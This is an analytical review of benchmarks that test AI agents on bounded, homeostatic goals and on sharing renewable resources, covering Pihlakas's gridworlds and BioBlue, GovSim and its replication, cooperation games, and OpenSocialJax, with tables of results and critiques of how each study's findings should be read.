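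However large performance objectives grow, they should not outweigh safety objectives. In the example, an agent with no food loses eight points. If every coin were worth one point, nine coins would more than make up for starving. With the logarithm it takes 2,980 coins, which is much better, but the agent would still starve itself for that many. Pihlakas mentions a stricter rule from Vamplew and colleagues, under which an agent first brings its safety objectives up to a threshold and only then maximises the others.

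### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe trade-offs like these with indifference curves, each connecting all the combinations of two goods that someone considers equally good. The table shows three ratings for each of three combinations of food and water.

| Food, water | Sum | Sum of square roots | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |

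If only the sum matters, food and water are perfect substitutes, so nine units of food and one of water are as good as five of each, and the indifference curves are straight lines. If only the smaller amount matters, food and water are perfect complements, and the curves are L-shaped. Pihlakas gives the example of shoes, where extra right shoes are almost worthless without matching left ones.

The square roots fall between these extremes. The agent accepts less water in return for more food, but needs more and more food to make up for each further unit of water it gives up. Its indifference curves are convex, meaning they bend towards the origin. Eight units split equally are as good as ten split nine to one. Gold and silver with diminishing returns also have convex curves. The benchmark does not yet include perfect complements.

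A homeostatic objective fits none of the three patterns, because they all assume that more is never worse. If the agent loses points for the squared distance from a target of five units each of food and water, the curves of equal score are circles around (5, 5), and ten units of each are as bad as none. Overeating can't make up for thirst even if the agent adds its food and water scores, because eating beyond the target only lowers the total.

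### Most learners failed, apparently by not eating

Pihlakas ran all the environments on a 7 by 7 grid whose outer ring is wall, so agents move within the inner 5 by 5 squares. He tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three neural network designs. Each of the nine combinations had 100 trials per environment. In each trial, the agent trained from scratch for about a million steps, then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps each.

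GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had one trial per environment because of the cost. It played one training episode and one test episode, and saw its rewards only during training. Two agents that don't learn served as baselines. One moved at random, and the other followed handwritten rules that should come close to the best possible score.

The table shows average scores on changing maps, where the test maps differed from those used in training.

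| Environment | Random | Nine learners | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | −1.22 to 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | −49.22 to 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 0.20 to 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
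| The same with gold | −177.25 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| The same with gold and silver | −176.47 | −183.42 to −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Food Sharing | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

These scores appear to be averages per step, with about 20 points for each step spent eating. On changing maps, only DQN mastered the first three environments. A2C scored below the random agent even in Food Unbounded, so its failures in harder environments are weak evidence about homeostasis or sharing.

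DQN failed in Food Homeostasis even though it had no trouble finding food in the warm-up. The scores suggest that the learners hardly ate at all, although Pihlakas designed the environment to expose agents that simply maximise, which would be expected to eat too much. GPT-4o-mini and two of the A2C designs on a fixed map scored exactly −92.75, and all three scored exactly twice that, −185.50, when they also needed water. An agent that never ate would get the same score on every map, whereas an overeating agent's score would depend on how soon it reached the food. The worst scores in Food Sharing, which has no penalty for overeating, are also close to −93. So −92.75 is probably the score for never eating, and learners that scored −91 did little better.

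The software records separate figures for too little and too much food, which would settle the matter, but the paper's results give only one total per environment. The separate figures would also help explain why GPT-4o-mini scored about 16 points more once gold was available. It may have eaten or drunk a little, or collected gold while it starved. Results from a benchmark designed around separate objectives should distinguish these cases.

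The averages also don't show rare failures. In some cases, Pihlakas saw DQN do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. He argues that even one failure could mean considerable risk in long-term use.

### Why the random agent won the sustainability test

In Food Sustainability, regrowth depends on the remaining stock, as in the Commons Game, but new food tiles appear in random places. No new food appears anywhere while the agent is eating.

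The random agent scored 9.04, about twice as much as the best learner and far more than the handwritten rules. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to stumble on the food, which meanwhile spreads all over the map. An agent that walks straight to the food and eats it stops this spread early. The handwritten rules do this because they are the same for every environment and make almost no allowance for sustainability.

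The Commons Game had a similar early phase, in which unskilled agents kept the stock healthy by accident, but a lone agent on a small map learned to spare apples. In Food Sustainability, the agent is also alone and would keep everything it saved, so it faces no social dilemma. Yet none of the learners matched an agent that moves at random, probably because restraint requires staying away from food for a long stretch at the start, which a learner rarely tries once it has discovered that eating is rewarded.

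### One food tile for two agents

Food Sharing is the only environment in which Pihlakas tested more than one agent. Two agents share a single food tile that never runs out, but only one can eat at a time. An agent gets cooperation points whenever the other one eats.

Because the tile never runs out, the agents can't overuse it, and the pair's total food is the same whether they take turns or one of them eats all the time. Only the hunger penalty makes it worse for the pair when one agent keeps the tile to itself.

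How much of a dilemma this leaves depends on whether the agents also learn from the cooperation points. Pihlakas does not specify this, and his framework allows designers to hide a score from the agents. An invented two-step version illustrates the effect. Eating is worth one point per step, and an agent that gets no food in either step loses two points. Agents that cooperate take turns, while a defector keeps the tile if it can. If both defect, each has an even chance of reaching it first.

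| Points when the other eats | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Without cooperation points, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed disappears once the other agent's meal is worth as much as an agent's own, and the dilemma disappears when it is worth twice as much.

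The published totals indicate roughly how large the real cooperation points are. If eating earns 20 points per step here too, two agents sharing one tile can average at most 10 points each per step from food. The handwritten rules averaged 41.50 on changing maps and 48.50 on a fixed one, so the totals must include cooperation points. Each step in which the other agent eats must then be worth at least 77 points, nearly four times as much as eating. If the learners trained on these points, they had no reason for greed, though they might still have feared going hungry. Otherwise, they faced the full dilemma, and their scores depended mostly on letting the other agent eat, which their training gave them no reason to do.

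On changing maps, none of the learners scored better than −81.79. On a fixed map, the best DQN design reached −5.50 and the best PPO design −3.64. PPO reached this score when each agent had its own network, but only −43.88 when the two agents shared one. The other PPO designs and all the A2C designs stayed near −90 or below. Much of the failure on changing maps therefore seems to come from unfamiliar surroundings rather than unwillingness to share. GPT-4o-mini scored 11.35 on a changing map, higher than any learner on either kind of map, but in a single test episode.

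### Language models without a map

A language model may fail in a gridworld only because it has trouble navigating, so *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) uses tasks without a map. At each step, the model reads a few numbers and replies with the amounts to harvest or consume. It sees each score separately, without a total, and the full record of its earlier choices and their results. The paper tests Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps per model on each of four tasks.

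In the first task, the model harvests potatoes. If $P$ is the stock and the model takes $h$, the next stock is

$$\min\left(20,\; (P-h+1)^{1.1}\right)$$

Starting from a full stock of 20, a model can take five potatoes at every step forever. If it takes everything, only one grows back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. In one run it ended up repeatedly taking two, three, then four potatoes while the stock stood at 20. The instructions may have encouraged caution by stating that nothing would grow back if the models took all the potatoes.

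In the second task, the model must keep one bodily level near a target while random changes push it up or down. Consuming a unit earns one point and raises the level by one. There is no penalty within ten units of the target, but beyond that the model loses ten points for every unit of distance. Both models mostly kept the level near the target. When it was too high, they also consumed nothing and waited for it to fall.

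The third task has two such levels, which don't affect each other, and both models often drove one of them far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption of one resource by five units at almost every step. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. For that step it earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for excess.

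The fourth task has diminishing returns. The model divides up to ten units per step between two resources, which start at totals of 110 and 120. When a total rises from $T$ to $T'$, the model earns

$$\log_{1.01} T' - \log_{1.01} T$$

The agent also loses points when the totals for the two resources drift apart. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly at first, but put all ten units into the first resource on each of the last 90 steps. By the end, those ten units earned 0.9 points, whereas they would have earned 6.3 in the other resource. The penalty for imbalance was then 460 points per step. Excluding this penalty, the run earned 254 points, and would have earned about 337 if it had finished with equal totals. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that balance was beneficial improved performance, but some runs still failed.

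Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They published examples from logs they read by hand, and they note that some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post on the same experiments, that averages would blur the patterns because failures start at different steps and may favour either resource. This is a good reason not to average the curves, but they could still have counted how many of the ten runs failed.

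### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failing models to runaway optimisers, which push one quantity ever higher at the expense of everything else. The two researchers offer several explanations without testing them. The models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. Their training may have combined different goals in a weighted sum, so that pursuing only one was often good enough. Long, monotonous tasks may shift a model's internal state. Or the models may continue the pattern of their own recent answers instead of following the instructions. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract offers only this last explanation and leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives.

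The published examples fit repetition better than maximisation. Consumption that rises by five each time could come from either, but a model that cycles through two, three and four while potatoes go to waste isn't maximising anything. Researchers could test this by rerunning the tasks with only the current numbers, since the models don't need the record of earlier steps. If the runaway consumption disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause.

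Whatever the cause, a bounded goal in the instructions did not reliably produce bounded behaviour in these two models. Both models are now old, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### Do bounded goals make agents less greedy?

The benchmarks rest on a broader argument, which Pihlakas sets out in the essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. An agent that maximises an unbounded quantity can always gain by taking more, so it never has a reason to stop. An agent with a target does have one, because going past the target harms the very objective it was pursuing. If it has several needs, it does best to attend to whichever is furthest from its target. The essay suggests penalising the squared distance from each target. If $x_i$ is the current level of need $i$, $x_i^*$ its target and $w_i$ its importance, this gives

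$$-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

This rule penalizes a shortfall of four units sixteen times as much as a shortfall of one unit. Once all needs are near their targets, the agent can stop acting. Pihlakas adds that such an agent would be easier to interrupt or redirect, since it has little to lose when people change its targets. That is true only if the agent's objective gives no weight to meeting its present targets later.

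In a commons, the argument works as long as there is enough for everyone. Suppose two agents need six fish a day each, and the lake can replace twelve. Neither gains by taking a seventh fish, whereas two maximisers would still compete for every one. But if the lake can replace only ten, the agents are in conflict again. Under the squared penalty, each loses one point if both take five fish. If one takes six and leaves four, it loses nothing and the other loses four points. Each agent therefore has an incentive to take six, and if both do, the stock shrinks. Bounded goals limit each agent's demand, but total demand still grows with the number of agents.

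Time creates a similar problem. In the essay, Pihlakas acknowledges that a need satisfied today returns tomorrow, so its demand has no limit over the long run, and that saving money or guarding against future risks can remain unbounded. An agent that might find the lake empty next week has a reason to stockpile fish now, even if it could not eat them today. The agent may also spend all its effort on a need it can never fully satisfy, because that need always remains the furthest from its target. Pihlakas says that some needs may have to be given up for this reason.

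Pihlakas also lists the coordination of several homeostatic agents as an open problem, which he suggests will probably require some hierarchy of authority, with the people at the top accountable for what their systems do. Neither set of experiments tests whether bounded goals lead agents to leave more for others. In the gridworlds, the homeostatic agents were alone and apparently starved, and the language models were given descriptions of their rewards but not trained on them. A direct test would put bounded and unbounded agents in the same shared world and compare how much they leave. An environment Pihlakas plans could serve as a starting point. Its agents would share two or more types of resource, only one agent at a time could use a resource, and each agent would need more than one type.

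## GovSim: language models sharing a renewable resource

In the potato task, a language model managed a renewable stock alone. GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) has five language models share one stock and lets them talk to each other. Its 2024 paper, *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested models from several companies. GovSim has no map, so agents can't fail by getting lost.

### One month at the lake

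In the fishery scenario, five copies of the same model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program distributes the fish at random, one ton at a time. A mayor controlled by the program then announces who caught what, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. They can make promises and complain, but they have no fines or other means of enforcement. Each agent then records what to remember and plans ahead.

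At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. The instructions tell agents to optimise their own income over many months, without mentioning when the run ends.

The pasture and pollution scenarios use the same numbers. In the pasture, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water.

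### The largest sustainable catch

If the lake holds $h$ tons and the group takes $x$, the stock doesn't shrink as long as

$$2(h - x) \geq h, \quad\text{or}\quad x \leq \frac{h}{2}$$

Each of the five agents can therefore take a tenth of the stock, which is ten tons when the lake is full. Over 12 months that adds up to 120 tons each. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets only 20 tons.

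Under a quota of ten tons, a single extra ton can empty the lake. If one agent takes 11 tons in the first month and everyone takes ten after that, the lake starts the following months with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the seventh harvest takes the last fish. The shortfall doubles every month, just as the fish do. With a quota of nine, a full lake can absorb five extra tons in any month. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as overly cautious because it often argued for limits below the sustainable catch, but such a margin is sensible when agents can't enforce a quota.

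Agents can sometimes catch more in the long run by temporarily taking less than the largest sustainable catch. If the lake's fish stock has fallen to 60 tons, five agents can take six tons each every month indefinitely. If they take only two tons each for one month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and from then on they can take ten tons each every month.

GovSim's main measures are survival time, which is the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate, which is the percentage of runs that last all 12 months. It also measures equality and efficiency. Efficiency is the group's catch as a percentage of 600 tons. Over-usage is the percentage of catches that exceed an agent's sustainable share, and it can be high even when the group's total catch is sustainable. For example, if two agents take 12 tons each and three take eight each, the total is 48 tons and the lake refills, but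 40% of the catches count as over-usage.

### Survival in 2024

The table shows survival rates over five runs per scenario.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

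Most of the other models, including Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Claude 3 models, used up the resource in the first month or two. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The models' results differ across the three scenarios, even though the regrowth rule is the same in all of them. GPT-4 Turbo survived every fishery run and no pasture run. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has two, grass and sheep. But Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture and failed every pollution run, so the number of quantities can't be the whole explanation.

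Survival also hides a good deal of waste. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents caught only 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Silence and newcomers

The researchers removed the group chat for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-usage rose by 22 percentage points, but average survival time fell by only about a month, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the fishery, none of the four models survived for a shorter time without chat. The effect was larger elsewhere: in the pollution scenario, GPT-4o lasted 9.2 months with chat and 2.4 without. The paper calls communication critical, but this is much truer of some combinations of model and scenario than of others.

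In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The average survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. All the fishery runs still lasted 12 months, but no pasture or pollution run did. The comparison doesn't isolate the newcomer's effect, because the original four agents' fishery instructions also changed to describe them as locals who care about their village.

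For the fishery, the paper's table of results uses GPT-4 Turbo's figures as the baseline, apparently by mistake. Compared with GPT-4o's own figures, the average catch rose from 71 to 81 tons after the newcomer arrived. GPT-4o had been leaving fish uncaught, so a greedier agent could take more.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model. The models tested in both studies passed or failed as before. They also put DeepSeek-V3, which had passed with a nearly perfect catch, in the same group as GPT-4o mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month when it played without other models.

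| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o mini agents | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

Agents can't talk until after the first harvest, and by then groups with three or more GPT-4o mini agents had little of the resource left. In groups with fewer, the GPT-4o mini agents agreed to take less after the other agents objected.

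Agreeing on a quota may not be enough, however. In one published conversation, a GPT-4o mini agent had caught 20 tons, and a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed ten tons each from then on. If the other four agents had caught ten tons each, the lake would have recovered only to 80 tons, and five catches of ten tons a month would have emptied it in the fourth month. The DeepSeek-V3 agents avoided this by taking less when the stock was low. Groups of four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, about as long as a fixed quota of ten tons would allow.

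### Arithmetic or restraint?

When five GPT-4o mini agents played together, each caught 20 tons in the first month, and equality was 100%. Together they took all the fish in the lake, when they should have taken only half. This looks more like a mistake about regrowth than greed.

*Cooperate or Collapse* tested such skills separately, with 150 questions for each. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B always calculated the sustainable catch correctly when the question stated that everyone would take the same amount, and did so 76% of the time when it didn't. But when simply asked how much it would catch, the model chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time.

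Across models, the share of sustainable choices in this last test strongly predicted survival time ($R^2 = 0.92$). This is only weak evidence of causation, since larger models tended to do better at everything.

Average survival time rose by four months when the models were given a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B went from failing every fishery run to surviving them all. In the replication, GPT-4o mini reached the maximum catch of 120 tons.

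But the prompt states that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than the sustainable catch, and it gives that number. The model doesn't have to calculate the limit, and it isn't asked the moral question. The improvement shows that many models will keep to a limit once they see it, but it may have nothing to do with moral reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving one group of models the number without mentioning everyone else, and asking another group the moral question without the number.

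Even a prompt that stated the limit didn't always help. With it, Llama-3-70B survived every pollution run but still failed every pasture run. The pasture version of the prompt is harder to follow, because it gives the limit in flocks per shepherd and then mentions ten hectares of grass.

### The same numbers in other words

Curvo and colleagues also adapted the fishery to a shared house where trash piles up, and agents must spend time removing it before the house becomes unlivable. Eight models that failed in the fishery also played this version, and five of them, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, survived every run.

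Curvo and colleagues call the two scenarios mathematically equivalent and suggest loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as an explanation. They also noticed that agents discussed taking turns, which never happened at the lake, and think the models may have learned this from text about household chores.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models tend to answer with large numbers. Catching a lot of fish harms the group at the lake, but removing a lot of trash helps the group in the house, so a model with this tendency would fail the first test and pass the second regardless of how it treats losses or chores. Asking the fishermen how many tons to leave in the lake would help separate these explanations, because a large number would then preserve the fish.

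GPT-4o mini's caution in the potato task, where the instructions warned it about taking everything, is consistent with this. Changing the language of the instructions had less effect. With Japanese instructions, DeepSeek-V3 still survived 12 months, GPT-4o 11 months and GPT-4o mini one month, although DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 to 86 tons.

A model may also do well at the lake because overfishing is the standard example of a tragedy of the commons, and its training data probably contain many versions of it. Changing the growth rate would make a remembered answer less useful. If the remaining stock multiplies by $g$ each month, the group can take

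$$h\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

When the lake is full, the largest sustainable catch is the familiar ten tons per agent at $g = 2$, but only four at $g = 1.25$. A model that still proposed ten would be repeating the usual answer without working it out. Using an invented resource with an unfamiliar name would make the test stricter.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Better arithmetic should help agents at the lake, where restraint benefits them in the long run, but it may hurt where an agent gains by being selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Agents could contribute tokens to a pot, which grew by 60% and was split equally. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

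Each round, agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group got 20 extra tokens and could spend one to give another member a token or take three away. If everyone in this group contributed everything, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. Agents could not talk to each other. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

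| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the others. But o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort rose, which is unexpected given the paper's title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in their training could have caused the lower contributions.

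GPT-4o mini never free-rode here, but it emptied the lake in GovSim. If it were simply selfish, it should have free-ridden here too. It more likely emptied the lake because it failed to account for how the fish population regrows.

By 2026 the contrast between the two kinds of model had disappeared in one-shot games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. All six always defected when they played a game only once, with or without reasoning. Since the models had instructions to pursue their own payoff, this shows that they understood the game, but it doesn't show how they would act if they could choose their own goals.

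Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can give selfish players a reason to cooperate. Players could meet repeatedly, see the past behaviour of new partners, sign contracts, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition was much less effective when partners varied.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator two points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator could instead cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for anyone who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates.

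GovSim agents meet repeatedly and can talk, but have no contracts or mediator. Their partners stay the same, apart from the newcomer. The *CoopEval* results suggest that groups that manage the lake well might do worse if their members kept changing.

### When a limit becomes a target

GovSim's universalization prompt helped by stating a limit, but a stated limit can also encourage agents to ask for more. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents share 100 units of computing capacity for one round. Each agent saw what everyone needed, then requested an amount. If the requests exceeded the capacity, each agent received a proportional share. The program counted at most 30 units of any request.

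The agents knew about this cap of 30 in one version of the game but not in another. Among agents that needed less than 30, knowing the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when their goal was their own payoff. When their goal was everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers back to 0. The effect is small, and nothing grows back in this game, so the result doesn't show what a visible quota would do to a fishery over many months.

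With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini used the capacity less efficiently when told to maximise total welfare (0.83) than when told to maximise its own payoff (0.997). Some agents apparently reasoned that serving everyone meant requesting enough for everyone, so the requests added up to far more than the agents needed. Abdullah X found this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. If it is correct, agents can waste a shared resource because they misunderstand a cooperative goal.

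### Inferring objectives from choices

It is hard to tell from a catch of ten tons whether an agent is selfish and wants to fish next month, or cares about the lake or its neighbours. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate such motives by estimating from a model's choices how much weight it gives to its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. MOMAland's designers, by contrast, build several objectives into the rewards.

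They also estimate how well the model plans. If $U$ is the utility of the outcomes so far, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U(s') - U(s) + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\delta$ is the discount factor. A second parameter gives the chance that the model looks only one step ahead. Others allow for imprecise choices, a habit of repeating the last action, and occasional choices unrelated to value. Without these parameters, an agent that empties a lake because it plans badly would appear not to care about the lake.

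Abels and colleagues gave language models 24 different personas, such as someone who cares strongly about the environment. The models then played a public goods game, a common-pool resource game and a collective-risk dilemma. They also took 15 standard tests of preferences from economics and psychology. The tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but the weights estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others. These weights broadly matched the personas, though they varied between models and games.

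The estimates depend on an assumption about how the model predicts its partner will behave. If a model wrongly predicts that its partner will be greedy, Abels and colleagues could mistake its caution for selfishness. The researchers also chose the four objectives, so the method can't detect any others.

GovSim would be a useful place to apply this method because its three scenarios share one regrowth rule. Weights estimated from a model's catches at the lake should therefore also predict how many sheep it sends to the pasture. If they don't, the estimates are specific to the fishing scenario. Announcing the final month would also help distinguish an agent that cares about the lake from one that spares fish only for future income, since the second would have no reason to leave any fish that month.

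## OpenSocialJax: apples of several colours under hidden rules

OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, hides some of its rules and draws new ones for every episode. Language models have to discover them by moving around a map with four other agents. In GovSim, by contrast, the fish regrow by the same rule in every run, so a model may do well by recalling a familiar answer. OpenSocialJax has two games, OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup, which extend Commons Harvest and Clean Up from SocialJax, the suite that Guo and colleagues built to speed up training.

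### Sixty million sets of rules

OpenHarvest has six patches of apples, each randomly assigned one of five colours. Apples start unripe, then become ripe, over-ripe and finally rotten. After an agent eats an apple, its cell grows a new one only while there are other apples nearby, as in the Commons Game. After an apple rots, its cell grows a new one whether or not there are apples nearby, so leaving apples uneaten never permanently shrinks the patch.

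The agents' instructions explain all this. They do not state how many points each colour pays at each stage, or how the stage at which an agent eats an apple affects the speed of regrowth. For every colour, the three stages pay 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points in some order. In one published log, a cyan apple paid 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 over-ripe. Three payoffs can go to three stages in 3! = 6 ways, and so can three speeds of regrowth. Each colour therefore has 6 × 6 = 36 possible rules, and five colours together have

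$$(3! \times 3!)^5 = 6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$$

Fewer of these differences matter in any one episode, because most maps lack at least one colour. If all colours are equally likely, a map has about 3.7 colours on average. With four colours, there are 36⁴ (about 1.7 million) relevant rule sets, still far too many to memorise.

The stage that gives the highest reward is not necessarily the one that regrows fastest. In this invented example, green apples take 15 steps to pass from one stage to the next, and the number of nearby apples stays the same.

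| Stage at which the agent eats | Points | Steps to regrow | Steps to reach the stage | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ripe | 1 | 80 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Over-ripe | 0.25 | 40 | 30 | 0.4 |

An agent with this tree to itself would earn more than twice as much by eating the apples unripe. But if four others share the tree, the next apple will probably go to one of them. An agent that eats a ripe apple gets the whole extra half point, while the slower regrowth affects all five agents. If the orders of reward and regrowth speed are independent and every order is equally likely, the stage with the highest reward also regrows fastest for one colour in three, and this conflict disappears.

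In OpenCleanup, the hidden rules instead concern how to clean the river. Waste comes in five hues and three shades, and a useful shot either clears a cell or lightens it by one shade. To get a working tool, an agent must pick up two of four base tools in the right order, and it learns what the pair does only by firing. An agent working alone must switch tools to turn a dark cell into water, but several agents with different tools can also work on the cell in sequence.

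### Five trials under the same rules

An episode has five agents and five trials of at most 400 steps. The map and hidden rules stay the same throughout, but the apples and waste reset before each trial. Each agent sees its own score and an area of 11 by 11 squares, and is told that only the apples it eats itself count toward its score. Agents can watch each other but cannot talk.

After each trial, the model rewrites its notes as a short list of lessons and plans for the next trial. The software separately records every payoff and tool effect the agent observed. The benchmark therefore tests what agents try and how they use the results more than it tests memory.

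Guo and colleagues tested three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna) and five open ones. They first ran teams of five copies of the same model on three seeds per game. Each seed fixes one map and one set of rules.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns in both games and divided them among its copies about as evenly as any other model. The table shows the results for OpenHarvest, and its last column is the return divided by the points per apple.

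| Model | Payoffs known at the end | Apples eaten at best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
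| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

An agent that ignored ripeness would average about 0.58 points per apple, the mean of the three payoffs. Four models did barely better, although they had identified about 70% or more of the payoffs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash identified as many payoffs as Claude Opus 5.5 but earned a third less.

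Claude's agents ate about 17% more apples than the average of the other seven models and earned about 29% more per apple, so better timing accounts for more of their lead than a larger harvest does. The two are hard to separate completely, because an agent that waits for the right stage also leaves apples hanging, which helps nearby apples regrow.

An agent that knows an apple will give a larger reward later may still eat it early to keep a rival from taking it. If an unripe apple gives a reward of 0.5 and a ripe one gives 1, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival taking the apple first is less than half. The other models ate 38% to 55% of their apples before the stage with the highest reward, and competition may explain some of this. Running each model alone on a map would show how much. The measure also leaves out regrowth, so it would count the patient owner of the green tree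 as eating too early.

### Every orchard runs out

No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. Even a perfectly cooperative team should eat everything just before the end, so whether a team failed depends on how early it ate the last apple. The GPT and open models ate all the apples early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Their returns stayed close to those of a scripted greedy policy.

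Claude's teams kept their orchards productive for much longer. After the first trial, one agent wrote that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. The orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and then their lifetimes shortened. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was pointless because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would strip the patches anyway. The agents had first learned from experience how apples regrow, and later that others took most of the regrown apples.

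### Fewer hands at the river

Learning the rules helped teams in OpenCleanup. Most models spent between a quarter and a third of the first trial testing tools, and most teams took about 60 or 70 steps to clear their first cell. In later trials they usually cleared it within 25 steps. Claude's teams ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at step 47 on average in later trials. Agents that knew two or three tool recipes cleaned 15.6 cells per 100 steps of crafting and cleaning, compared with 9.3 for agents that knew one.

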